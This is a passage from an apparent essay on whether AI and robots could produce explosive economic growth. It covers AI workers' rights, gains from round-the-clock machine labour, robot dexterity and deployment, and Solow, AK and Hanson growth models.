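These calculations assume that whoever pays for an artificial worker owns it and keeps everything it earns. Shulman questions whether that would always be right. He told 80,000 Hours that there will probably be vast numbers of AIs with desires, and that many of them could have lives that go well or badly. In a paper with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he proposes that people should not force AIs to work, and should not create AIs that wish they had never existed. He considers this a bare minimum, and says that nobody has a plan for meeting it.

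It's also hard to know which systems such rules should protect. According to Shulman, most philosophers see no moral importance in whatever preferences current systems may have. Asking the systems doesn't help much, because developers have trained chatbots to say they have no feelings, so a chatbot would probably say this whether or not it was true.

If the law let AIs keep their own earnings, the people who paid to build them would be in the same position as the parents in Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's example. But artificial workers might be so cheap that even a small share of their earnings would attract investors. Binder's $30,000 robot would produce about $260,000 worth of work a year. An investor entitled to a fifth of that would receive $52,000 a year and recover the cost in about seven months. Parents entitled to a fifth of a child's wages would receive nothing until the child grew up.

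Limited rights for AIs might therefore slow investment without stopping it. But requiring an AI to work until it had repaid its cost would be close to what Friedman called partial slavery, and a ban on forced labour might forbid it. Developers could try to create AIs that wanted to work, although people would surely disagree about whether that was acceptable. If AIs were free to refuse, investors would face the problem Friedman saw in lending to students, because their return would depend on the worker's cooperation.

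## How much does working around the clock add?

Binder's $30,000 robot, working day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked only a full-time employee's hours, paying for itself would take six months. Longer hours could also make a fully automated economy grow faster, though by less than the difference in hours suggests.

### Hours in a year and in a lifetime

The median full-time employee in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, usually worked 40.5 hours a week in 2019 (OECD, 2021). With a couple of weeks off, that comes to about 2,000 hours a year. A machine that never stopped would work all 8,760 hours in a year, or about 4.4 times as long.

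The gap is usually wider if we include part-time workers. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table of OECD data from a Japanese labour research institute, gives 2024 averages of 1,810 hours for American employees, 1,294 for Germans and 2,308 for Mexicans. A machine could work 4.8 times the average American's hours, 6.8 times the average German's and 3.8 times the average Mexican's. Human working hours are still falling, but the OECD puts the recent decline at only about 0.24% a year.

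No machine works all 8,760 hours in a year. A robot that spent a fifth of its time charging or under repair would work about 7,000, or 3.5 times as long as a full-time employee. The extra hours are also useful only if there is work to do at night. A robot waiter would have few customers at three in the morning, but a chip could work for someone on another continent.

The server in *The AI Industrial Explosion* has only enough computing power to match about 30 human brains at once. This flexibility lets it replace about 130 workers, because each of them works for less than a quarter of the year.

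People also spend much of their lives in education and retirement, and Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an AI would not. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. An 80-year life has about 700,000 hours, so an AI working continuously for that long would work 8.8 times as much.

We can also compare a machine with the average adult. According to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, 58% of people aged 15 and over in OECD countries had jobs in the third quarter of 2025. At 2,000 hours per job, that is about 1,160 hours per adult, and a machine could work 7.5 times as long. But this leaves out unpaid work such as looking after children, which some of the other 42% do, though others are unemployed or ill.

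An employer would care more about the factor of 4.4, because employers don't pay for the hours people spend at school or in retirement. Robots are also unlikely to last 80 years. But a robot that never stopped would work the 80,000 hours of a human career in just over nine years. Even if it wore out after five years, it would have worked as many hours as a person does in 22 years.

### A one-time gain or faster growth?

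Suppose people no longer needed sleep or leisure, and every worker put in 8,760 hours a year. In the Cobb–Douglas formula from the first section, 4.4 times as much labour produces 2.7 times as much output with the same machines. People would then invest in more machines, and once they had 4.4 times as many, output would also be 4.4 times as high.

At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 50 years to grow that much. Once the longer hours had raised output to a new level, growth would fall back towards its old rate, because the number of workers would still rise by only about 1% a year. Growth might stay high for somewhat longer if researchers used their extra hours to make discoveries faster.

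Now suppose that machines build machines. Let $h$ be the number of hours each machine runs in a year, and let $a$ be the fraction of a new machine that it builds in an hour, including a share of the factories and power stations the new machine will need. If new machines start work immediately and none wear out, their number grows at the rate

$$g = ah$$

Longer hours now raise the growth rate itself. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 4,000 hours of machine work to build another machine. If each machine works 2,000 hours a year, the growth rate is 0.5 per year and the number of machines doubles every 17 months. If each works around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, the growth rate is 2.19 per year and the number doubles in just under four months. After five years, the number of machines has grown 12-fold at the shorter hours and about 57,000-fold at the longer ones.

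When these machines work longer hours, they produce more machines as well as more goods, so each extra hour adds to the number of machines working the following year. People who work longer hours produce more goods but not more workers.

### How long do factories already run?

Real factories would gain much less than this, because many already run longer hours than any one worker. A factory can run around the clock all week by rotating four or five crews.

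*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares four levels of equipment use in a fully automated economy. The figures below assume that labour is free and that all output goes into further growth.

| Equipment use | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.90 years |
| Round-the-clock staffing, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.82 years |
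| 168 hours a week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 0.50 years |

These rates compound continuously, so at 0.61 output rises by 84% in a year, and at 1.38 it roughly quadruples.

Running machines 168 hours a week, rather than as they are run now, makes growth 2.3 times as fast. Little of this gain comes from staffing factories at night and on weekends. Keeping machines busy during existing shifts raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.77, round-the-clock staffing raises it to 0.85, and eliminating downtime raises it to 1.38.

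Some downtime is unavoidable, because equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. Binder expects a robot economy to run its equipment between the two highest levels. His reasons are that robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, and that engineers could design factories to run continuously. Growth would then be 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as with current equipment use.

Machines that run longer may wear out sooner. The growth rates in the table assume that a machine loses the same share of its value each year however much it runs. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate with round-the-clock staffing would fall by about 2.5 percentage points, from 0.85 to roughly 0.83. The rate with no downtime would fall by about 9 points, to 1.29.

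The truth is probably in between, because moving parts wear out with use, but buildings and pipelines mostly deteriorate with age and weather. Official estimates of wear also include the value machines lose when better ones come along, a loss that wouldn't occur if technology were held fixed, as the calculation assumes. Extra wear therefore seems unlikely to cancel much of the gain.

Continuous work also reduces the number of artificial workers an economy has to build, a benefit the table leaves out because it treats labour as free. If artificial workers kept human hours, the economy would need 4.4 times as many of them to do the same work. Binder finds that making robots and computing power ten times as expensive would reduce the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 at current equipment use. Having to build 4.4 times as many artificial workers would presumably reduce it by less, but still noticeably.

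### Where longer hours help least

Chip factories, steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, because stopping and restarting them is expensive and can damage equipment. Artificial workers might run these plants better, but they couldn't add many hours. This limit matters especially for chips, since every artificial worker needs them.

Construction would gain much more from working around the clock. In the data behind the four growth rates, the working week is about 40 hours in construction and 46 in mining, compared with the equivalent of 140 in utilities such as power and water. Construction would also make up about 20% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, compared with about 5% today.

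Longer working hours don't shorten processes that already continue when no one is working. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows two weeks for factory-made concrete parts to cure and 30 to 60 days to grow the cells that produce biological drugs. These times stay the same even in a scenario where advanced AI speeds up most other steps.

A silicon wafer takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced chip factory. Binder assumes that AI could cut this to about a third, but most of the reduction would have to come from faster processing or less queueing, since the factory already runs at night.

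Biological research has similar limits. A robot laboratory could start a hundred cell cultures at once and check them at any hour, but each would still take just as long to grow. If each experiment depended on the result of the last and took 45 days, a series of ten would take at least 450 days. Longer hours would let the laboratory run more experiments at the same time, which helps only when researchers know in advance what they want to test.

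Binder uses a simple model to show how waiting affects growth. If new machines can start work only after a delay of $\tau$ years, the growth rate becomes

$$g = ah\,e^{-g\tau}$$

In the invented example, a six-month delay would lengthen the doubling time from 17 to 20 months if the machines worked 2,000 hours a year, and from just under four months to about seven if they worked 8,760 hours. Because the delay slows faster growth proportionally more, working nonstop would make growth about 2.9 times as fast with the delay, compared with 4.4 times without it.

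### 440 working years in 88 hours

Mathematics requires little waiting for physical processes. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents that could run code and exchange messages solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth.

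According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and verify it.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours makes 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. This is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem as the work went on.

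Working nonstop accounted for only a small part of the speed, far less than the number of agents did. At eight hours a day, five days a week, 88 hours of work would have taken 11 working days, or just over two weeks. Working nonstop reduced that to less than four days.

An agent-hour also differs greatly from an hour of human work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. That is roughly 150,000 per agent-hour, about as much text as a novel. A mathematician writes far less in an hour, but may discard bad ideas without writing them down.

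The 10,000 agents ran on versions of the same model, so they were probably more likely to make the same mistakes than 10,000 different mathematicians would be. OpenAI's staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The agents also sent each other 2.7 million messages. Some of the 880,000 hours therefore went into coordination, and some probably went into repeating one another's work.

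One person might not have solved the problem even in 440 years. Mathematicians had already failed to settle it for about 90 years. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, which leaves out the fluid's viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years for one person, but human mathematicians had not solved that problem either.

Cost may be a better basis for comparison. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The wider effort, which covered several problems, used 300 billion tokens. The software developer Simon Willison estimated that these would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost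 about $6.5 million. That would pay 65 mathematicians $100,000 each for a year, but nobody knows whether they would have found the proof.

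## Which tasks would AI and robots have to do, and how close are they?

The argument for explosive growth requires machines to match people only at the growth tasks: making machines, energy, buildings and chips, and doing research. An economy that builds its own factories needs workers who can pour a foundation and replace a worn bearing, which the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no way to do.

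### The jobs in an economy that builds itself

Binder worked out the industrial part of this list from the fastest-growing economy that American production methods allow. In that economy, robots and chips replace every worker, and all output goes into building more capacity. Industries that supply factories and equipment expand, and most others almost vanish. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery's share of output grows from 1.1% to 17.1%, and that of basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Making the robots takes up only 1.4% of output, and data centres 0.5%.

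A different mix of industries changes the mix of jobs, with far more people (or robots) in construction, machining and assembly. Binder used a US government database to divide each occupation into activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, and asked what a machine would need to take it over.

| Kind of work | Share of labour | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | just over half | Software only |
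| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% | Sensors and access to the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring, inspecting | 8% | Sensors, sometimes on a drone |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% | Robot arms and grippers |
| Manual work outdoors | about 10.5% | Rugged mobile machines |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | Bodies that can reach into awkward places |

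Only a third of the work is manual. Most of what a remote worker could do is routine paperwork, data collection and coordination. These jobs are somewhat less likely than American jobs in general to require a bachelor's degree, and far less likely to require a graduate degree.

The percentages measure how much labour each kind of work takes, not how essential it is. Installation and repair account for only about 6%, but a steelworks that can't repair its furnace soon stops making steel. The categories are also rough. Factory workers spend some of their time fixing machines, for example, and the database describes jobs as people do them now.

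### Why waiters, doctors and teachers drop out

An economy that puts all its output into growth buys only what helps it grow. A waiter's work adds to people's enjoyment but not to the number of machines. Doctors and teachers help production today by keeping workers healthy and training them, but artificial workers need neither service. Binder concludes that how fast such an economy can grow doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

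GDP includes everything people pay for, services as well as physical goods. Suppose goods make up a fifth of GDP and services the rest. If the output of goods doubles in a year while services stay the same, GDP at the old prices rises by 20%, which falls short of explosive growth. If goods double again the next year, GDP at those prices rises by 33%. But goods would probably be much cheaper by then, and statisticians using the new prices would give them less weight. Physical output could therefore start growing rapidly well before GDP grew by 30% a year.

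Binder's calculation also leaves out research, because it holds technology fixed. Somebody would still have to design the robots and automated factories first.

### Office work and research

By late 2026, AI could do some cognitive work that hardly any person can do, and it was getting better at handling situations it had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 tests this second ability with unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to explore and work out the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements, in a shorthand it developed itself.

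AI also does a growing part of the research that improves AI. Binder reports in an August 2026 article that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But Binder also describes failed attempts to hand a researcher's whole job to AI, and compares the model Claude running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand.

Running a factory, like running a shop, involves keeping track of orders, noticing when a supplier is late, and remembering what went wrong last month. A bad purchasing decision may not cause trouble for months, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof within hours. AI systems are also known to be weak at learning from experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which AI systems play a complex board game repeatedly, and the first results suggested that they struggle to improve with practice.

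Developers have released stronger models since that test, so the weakness may already be smaller. Still, there is much better evidence that AI can solve very hard problems than that it can run an ordinary business for a year, and the half of Binder's list that doesn't require a physical body is mostly the everyday work of running a business.

### Vehicles and instruments

Robots are better at moving around than at handling things. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI of what autonomous robots could do, found that navigation was their most mature ability. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but it has to be more accurate than that to pick up a glass. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks that work in mines with little human supervision.

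City streets are less predictable than mines. Waymo offered driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but people still help the cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks lists three groups of helpers. Customer agents answer passengers' calls, remote staff tell cars that get stuck what to do (to ignore a traffic light during a power cut, for instance), and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers left open. Waymo pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

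A taxi service with a few remote helpers has still eliminated most of its need for labour. Binder thinks Waymo expands slowly because today's AI isn't very smart, so the company must map each new city and adapt its software. A system with human-level understanding could skip that step. People need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest machines, and an AI's owner would have to pay for that training only once.

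Inspection needs even less new technology, since a factory can often mount a camera or gauge where a worker used to look. If the job requires walking around, a robot can often do it. Hyundai began using robot dogs in 2021 to patrol a plant, check equipment and look for spilled oil. A $29,000 drone called the Elios 3 inspects boilers and mine shafts, and can bump into walls without crashing.

### Robots that handle things

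For each task, Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot of any shape and asked how reliable and fast it was. They ignored machines that only repeat programmed movements, which rules out most of the robots in today's factories.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed |
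| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | Figure's humanoid was 95% accurate for an hour, but four times slower than a worker |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Serious limits in the lab | Robots succeeded with particular locks, but nobody showed that they could handle new ones |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Serious limits in the lab | Robots had plugged cables only into ports that were easy to reach |
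| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

The robots in these demonstrations were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but robots can make up for part of that by working longer hours. A robot that runs 20 hours a day can be 3.5 times slower than a full-time employee and still get as much done.

Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer the bigger problem. A robot trained in one place on one set of objects often fails in other places or with other objects. Warehouse robots avoid this problem because their owners can design the building to suit them. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of such robots above 99%.

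At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoid robots load parts into machines and succeed more than 98% of the time. Each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. At first the robots couldn't grip the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps.

A 98% success rate means one failure in every 50 attempts. At 40 seconds per attempt, a robot would fail about every half hour, and a person or machine would have to fix the problem. After a year at the plant, the robots had run for only about 1,000 hours, half of what one full-time employee works in a year.

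Most other humanoid robots in factories are also being tested. *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), a survey of such projects by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, describes a Figure robot that spent 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, placing metal parts in welding fixtures. The robot helped build more than 30,000 cars. In June 2026 a newer model arrived to do a harder job, taking mixed parts out of large containers and arranging them on carts in the right order.

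The next deployments also begin with simple work. Humanoids at the German supplier Schaeffler will start by handling boxes, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a warehouse rollout that depends on successful trials. Samsung plans to go further and automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents supervising the work.

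Homes matter little for industrial growth, but they are a good test of whether robots can apply their skills in new places, because every home is different. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford's finding that robots failed about 88% of household tasks. By September, Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between their success rates may not reflect progress. But Figure's comparison suggests that the right data can help robots a great deal in unfamiliar places.

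### Can a language model run a robot?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate a robot, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. In 2026, several groups tested how well language models control robots.

In November, Artificial Analysis had nine AI models control a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks, according to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack.

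*RoboDojo* (2026), a set of tests developed by several universities, measures precise movement separately from understanding. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. The model excelled at arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models did better at precision and worse when they had to work out what a task meant. One of them might have ranked first if the tests had included a few more precision tasks.

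An obvious solution is to combine language models with specialised models that turn camera images directly into arm movements. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models handled objects far better when they supervised a specialised model than when they controlled the arm themselves. Supervision made the specialised model slightly worse at tasks it already knew, but the strongest language models helped with tasks it couldn't do alone.

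Such systems also have to be affordable. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, the company Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the AI processing cost $164 per attempt. With better software and the same model, it succeeded every time, for about $13. But a typical attempt still took four minutes, compared with a few seconds for a person, and the AI cost about $190 an hour, more than six times the $30 wage in Binder's example.

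### Do robots need hands like ours?

Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s and doubts that today's humanoids will ever become dexterous. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

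Brooks's main argument is that nobody has developed a way to record touch comparable to those for speech and images. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit them, and so knew which information to keep. Figure and Tesla train their robots largely on video of people at work, but a video of someone tightening a bolt doesn't show how hard they push. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

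One result from the following months counts against the stronger version of this view. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had published 15 challenges for humanoids, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with robots that had no force sensors. Holson explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a camera near the fingers can film the rubber and the object deforming, and the images can be used to estimate how hard the robot is pressing.

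However, Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success rate on these challenges at only about 52%. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail, and that each step towards handling more situations seems to take ten times as much data. He still shortened his estimate of the time until home robots arrive, from at least 15 years to at least six.

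Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one but thinks industry can mostly do without one that does. People with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch, can farm and weld. A robot needn't hold a welding torch, because an engineer can bolt the torch to its arm. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crossed thread from the screw's resistance. Factories require dexterity today because engineers designed them for workers with hands, but engineers could design new factories differently.

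Brooks and Binder disagree less than it seems. Brooks mainly attacks the idea that humanoids could take over any manual job without changes to the workplace, and Binder expects the workplace to change. Brooks's company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, which gives him a commercial interest in the question but also shows that he doesn't think useful robots need human hands.

The match experiment offers some support to both. The woman was much faster with feeling in her fingertips, but she could light the match without it. Even then, she could feel the rest of her hand and the force in her muscles, and she had handled small objects all her life. People with hooks also use human judgement to work around their limitations. These examples show that a capable mind can do a lot with poor hands, so they support Binder's case only if AI becomes capable enough to improvise in the same way.

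Remote control tests the hardware more directly, because a robot that can do a job under a person's control must have a good enough body for it. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Binder notes that demonstrations with remote-controlled humanoids are less impressive. Operators can use them to load dishwashers and fold clothes slowly, but Binder found no examples of them digging or using power tools.

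### Cables, repairs and building sites

Cables are among the hardest things for a robot to handle because they bend unpredictably. A car's wiring harness is a branching bundle of cables, and workers still assemble most harnesses by hand. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but Binder knows of none that can route a harness from end to end. City News Service reports that humanoids are not expected to take on this work, or welding, painting and polishing, for at least eight years. Vedomosti notes that fixed robots already weld more cheaply than humanoids could, so the delay matters less for welding.

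Robots have made progress with easier versions of the problem. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims they succeed 99% of the time and work as fast as people. Another company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundries in three months. But the battery packs are all much alike, and so are the towels, and plugging in a cable is simpler than threading it through a machine.

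Repairs are difficult because no two breakdowns are quite the same. Binder expects a capable AI to be good at diagnosing faults and worries more about reaching them. A technician may have to undo a fastener at the back of a cabinet by touch alone, and Brooks's argument is strongest for this kind of work. Repairs can also be long. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) points out that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires the robot to remember what it has already done.

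Engineers could make many repairs easier by building equipment from modules. A robot would replace the broken module, and the delicate work would take place on a bench. Swapping modules is already common in aviation and data centres. Modular design would do little for existing equipment, but in an economy that doubled every year, at least seven-eighths of all equipment would be new after three years. The first doubling would be the most difficult, because almost everything in need of repair would have been built for human hands.

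Construction may be a bigger uncertainty than cables or repairs, because it would make up about a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Excavators and cranes already do most of the heavy work, but people still lay pipes in trenches, tie steel reinforcing bars together and guide hanging beams into place. Binder considers this work coarse enough for machines and imagines robot arms mounted on the lifts that now carry workers. However, nobody sells such a robot, and Binder acknowledges not having assessed construction task by task. Rivière and Denain found that robots on building sites mostly do single steps, such as bricklaying or demolition, and struggle because the sites keep changing.

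Binder guesses that the robots we could build today could not do a few percent of industrial tasks, even with a highly capable AI controlling them. People could do those tasks until robots can. In the first stage of Forethought's scenario, AI directs human workers. For example, a former office worker wearing a headset might reach into a cabinet while an AI explains which connector to pull.

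## What do growth models predict once labour can be manufactured?

If engineers overcome these obstacles and machines can do every growth task, standard growth models predict that output will keep growing for as long as people invest, even if nobody invents anything new. Whether growth becomes explosive depends mainly on how much an artificial worker costs and how much of its output the economy invests.

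### Why investment alone can't sustain growth today

The economist Robert Solow developed the basic model in the 1950s. Each year the economy invests a share $s$ of its output in new machines and buildings, while a share $\delta$ of the existing ones wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate

$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

where $Y$ is output and $K$ is capital, as before. Erdil and Besiroglu put American output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, so $Y/K$ is a little under one third. With a ratio of one third, an economy that invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year adds about 1.7% to its capital.

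This can't last if the number of workers and the level of technology stay fixed, because $Y/K$ falls as machines multiply. In the Cobb–Douglas formula from the first section, growth stops once capital has risen by 54% and output by only 15%, because all investment then goes to replacing worn-out machines. Investing more raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If 40% of output were invested, output would rise by 63% in total before growth stopped.

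### What changes when investors can buy workers

Now suppose investors can also buy artificial workers for $c$ dollars each. Their total capital is then $W = K + cL$, where $L$ is the number of artificial workers. They get the most output by spending a third of their money on ordinary machines and two thirds on workers, matching the exponents in the formula. If they keep to this split, doubling $W$ doubles both machines and workers, and so doubles output:

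$$Y = qW, \qquad g = sq - \delta$$

Here $q$ is the output from each dollar of capital, which now includes artificial workers. Textbooks usually write $q$ as $A$ and call this kind of model the AK model. Trammell and Korinek interpret $q$ as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Because $q$ doesn't fall as the economy expands, growth doesn't slow down, even though technology stays fixed throughout.

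But growth that lasts forever can still be slow. If $q$ were one third, like the present ratio of output to capital, investing 20% of output would produce growth of only 1.7% a year, and investing 40% would produce 8.3%. Even investing all output would produce growth of 28%, just short of explosive. An economy that invested 20% would need a $q$ of 1.75, more than five times the present ratio, to grow by 30% a year.

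The workers that investors buy must therefore also be cheap enough that a dollar of capital comes with much more labour than it does now.

### How cheap would artificial workers have to be?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this from American output, capital and employment. They give labour an exponent of 0.7 and, ignoring wear, find that

$$g \approx \frac{1262\,s}{c^{0.7}}$$

Growth is explosive if the cost of an artificial worker, $c$, is no more than $150,000 \times s^{10/7}$ dollars, where $s$ is the share of output that the economy invests. An estimate based on chip prices and how much computation a human brain performs puts that cost at about $15,000. At that price $q$ is about 1.5, and the economy would need to invest only 20% of its output for growth to be explosive, which is roughly what Americans invest now.

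The formula is correct, but the $15,000 price seems too low. That is roughly the cost of one year of computing, whereas the model needs the price of hardware that lasts several years. The chip in the example costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years, and does the work of about 1.6 brains, which comes to $37,500 per worker.

The table shows how much of its output the economy would have to invest to grow by 30% a year. Each row changes one assumption in the original calculation.

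| Assumption | Output per dollar of capital | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation ($15,000 per worker) | 1.5 | 20% |
| New investment takes two years on average to come into use | 1.5 | 32% |
| 30% of all capital wears out each year | 1.5 | 40% |
| A worker costs $37,500 | 0.79 | 38% |
| A worker costs $100,000 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Elasticity of substitution is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.56 | 53% |

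Erdil and Besiroglu's example is exactly at the threshold, so even a modest investment delay matters, though they consider such delays unimportant. With a two-year delay and no extra investment, growth would be 21%.

The higher price of $37,500 may be only a temporary problem. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would bring $37,500 down to $15,000 in just over three years. Their estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. They also acknowledge that explosive growth would look unlikely at current prices if matching a brain took ten times as much computation.

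The objection about the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is harder to dismiss. If a manufactured worker cost $15,000, investors would buy so many that each would have only about $6,400 of ordinary equipment, compared with about $390,000 for an American worker today. The Cobb–Douglas formula implies that a worker with a sixtieth of the equipment would still produce 29% as much. That may be true of some office work, but it's hard to believe of work in a steelworks.

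Estimates of the American elasticity that Erdil and Besiroglu cite range from 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.5, even free workers would reduce the required investment only to 32% of output, because the other machines would cost as much as before. Several East Asian countries have invested that much, so explosive growth would still be possible, but cheap workers and ordinary saving would no longer be enough to produce it. Binder's estimates from industrial data avoid this problem by including the equipment each industry actually uses.

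### What if some inputs can't be copied?

Hanson's 2001 model makes a more conservative assumption about copying, that doubling all inputs less than doubles output, as would happen if land were scarce. Labour receives 25% of output, computers 2%, and all other capital, including education, 50%. The remaining 23% reflects whatever the economy can't expand.

In Hanson's main example, the population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. (Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives this growth rate as 40%, but Hanson's paper has 45%.) If people still earned 5% of output from jobs that only humans could do, output would double every 27 months.

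Most of this increase comes from falling computer prices. With machine workers, Hanson's formula becomes

$$g = \frac{g_A + 0.27\,p}{0.23}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth of general technology and $p$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper, about 35% a year. If computer prices stopped falling, growth would be only 4.3%, even though the economy could still build as many workers as it wanted. Hanson's result therefore depends on continuing technical progress, unlike the AK model's.

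Long-run growth depends heavily on the size of the fixed share. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. They find that with a fixed share of 5%, growth would be 20 times the rate of technical progress, so progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year.

Without any progress, growth would eventually stop, but this could take a long time. If 5% of production depends on a fixed input, a thousandfold expansion of everything else reduces output per dollar of capital by only 29%. With Hanson's share of 23%, a tenfold expansion would reduce it by 41%. These calculations assume that other inputs can partly replace scarce resources. If they can't, resources set a hard limit, though Trammell and Korinek doubt that the economy will reach it in the foreseeable future.

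### Who would do the saving?

The models above treat $s$ as constant, but automation could change it. Trammell and Korinek point out that higher returns could lead people to save more or less. Automation also moves income from workers to owners, and people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines a possible trap in which workers' savings help pay for automation, but automation may reduce the wages from which workers save. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" to mean the point at which savings from physical capital and artificial labour can pay for further automation on their own.

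In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60 and save 5% of that, or 3. Owners receive 40 and save 30%, or 12. If continued automation costs 14 units a year, owners still need some of the workers' savings. Once owners receive 50 units, they save 15 and can pay for automation alone, provided its cost hasn't risen above 15.

In this example, breakaway would occur even if total output had slipped to 95, as long as owners still received 50. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can increase the savings that finance it even while slightly lowering output, because it moves income to the people who provide those savings. Their model does not estimate when a real economy would reach breakaway, but it suggests that a shortage of savings is more likely to slow automation early on than later.

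### What research adds

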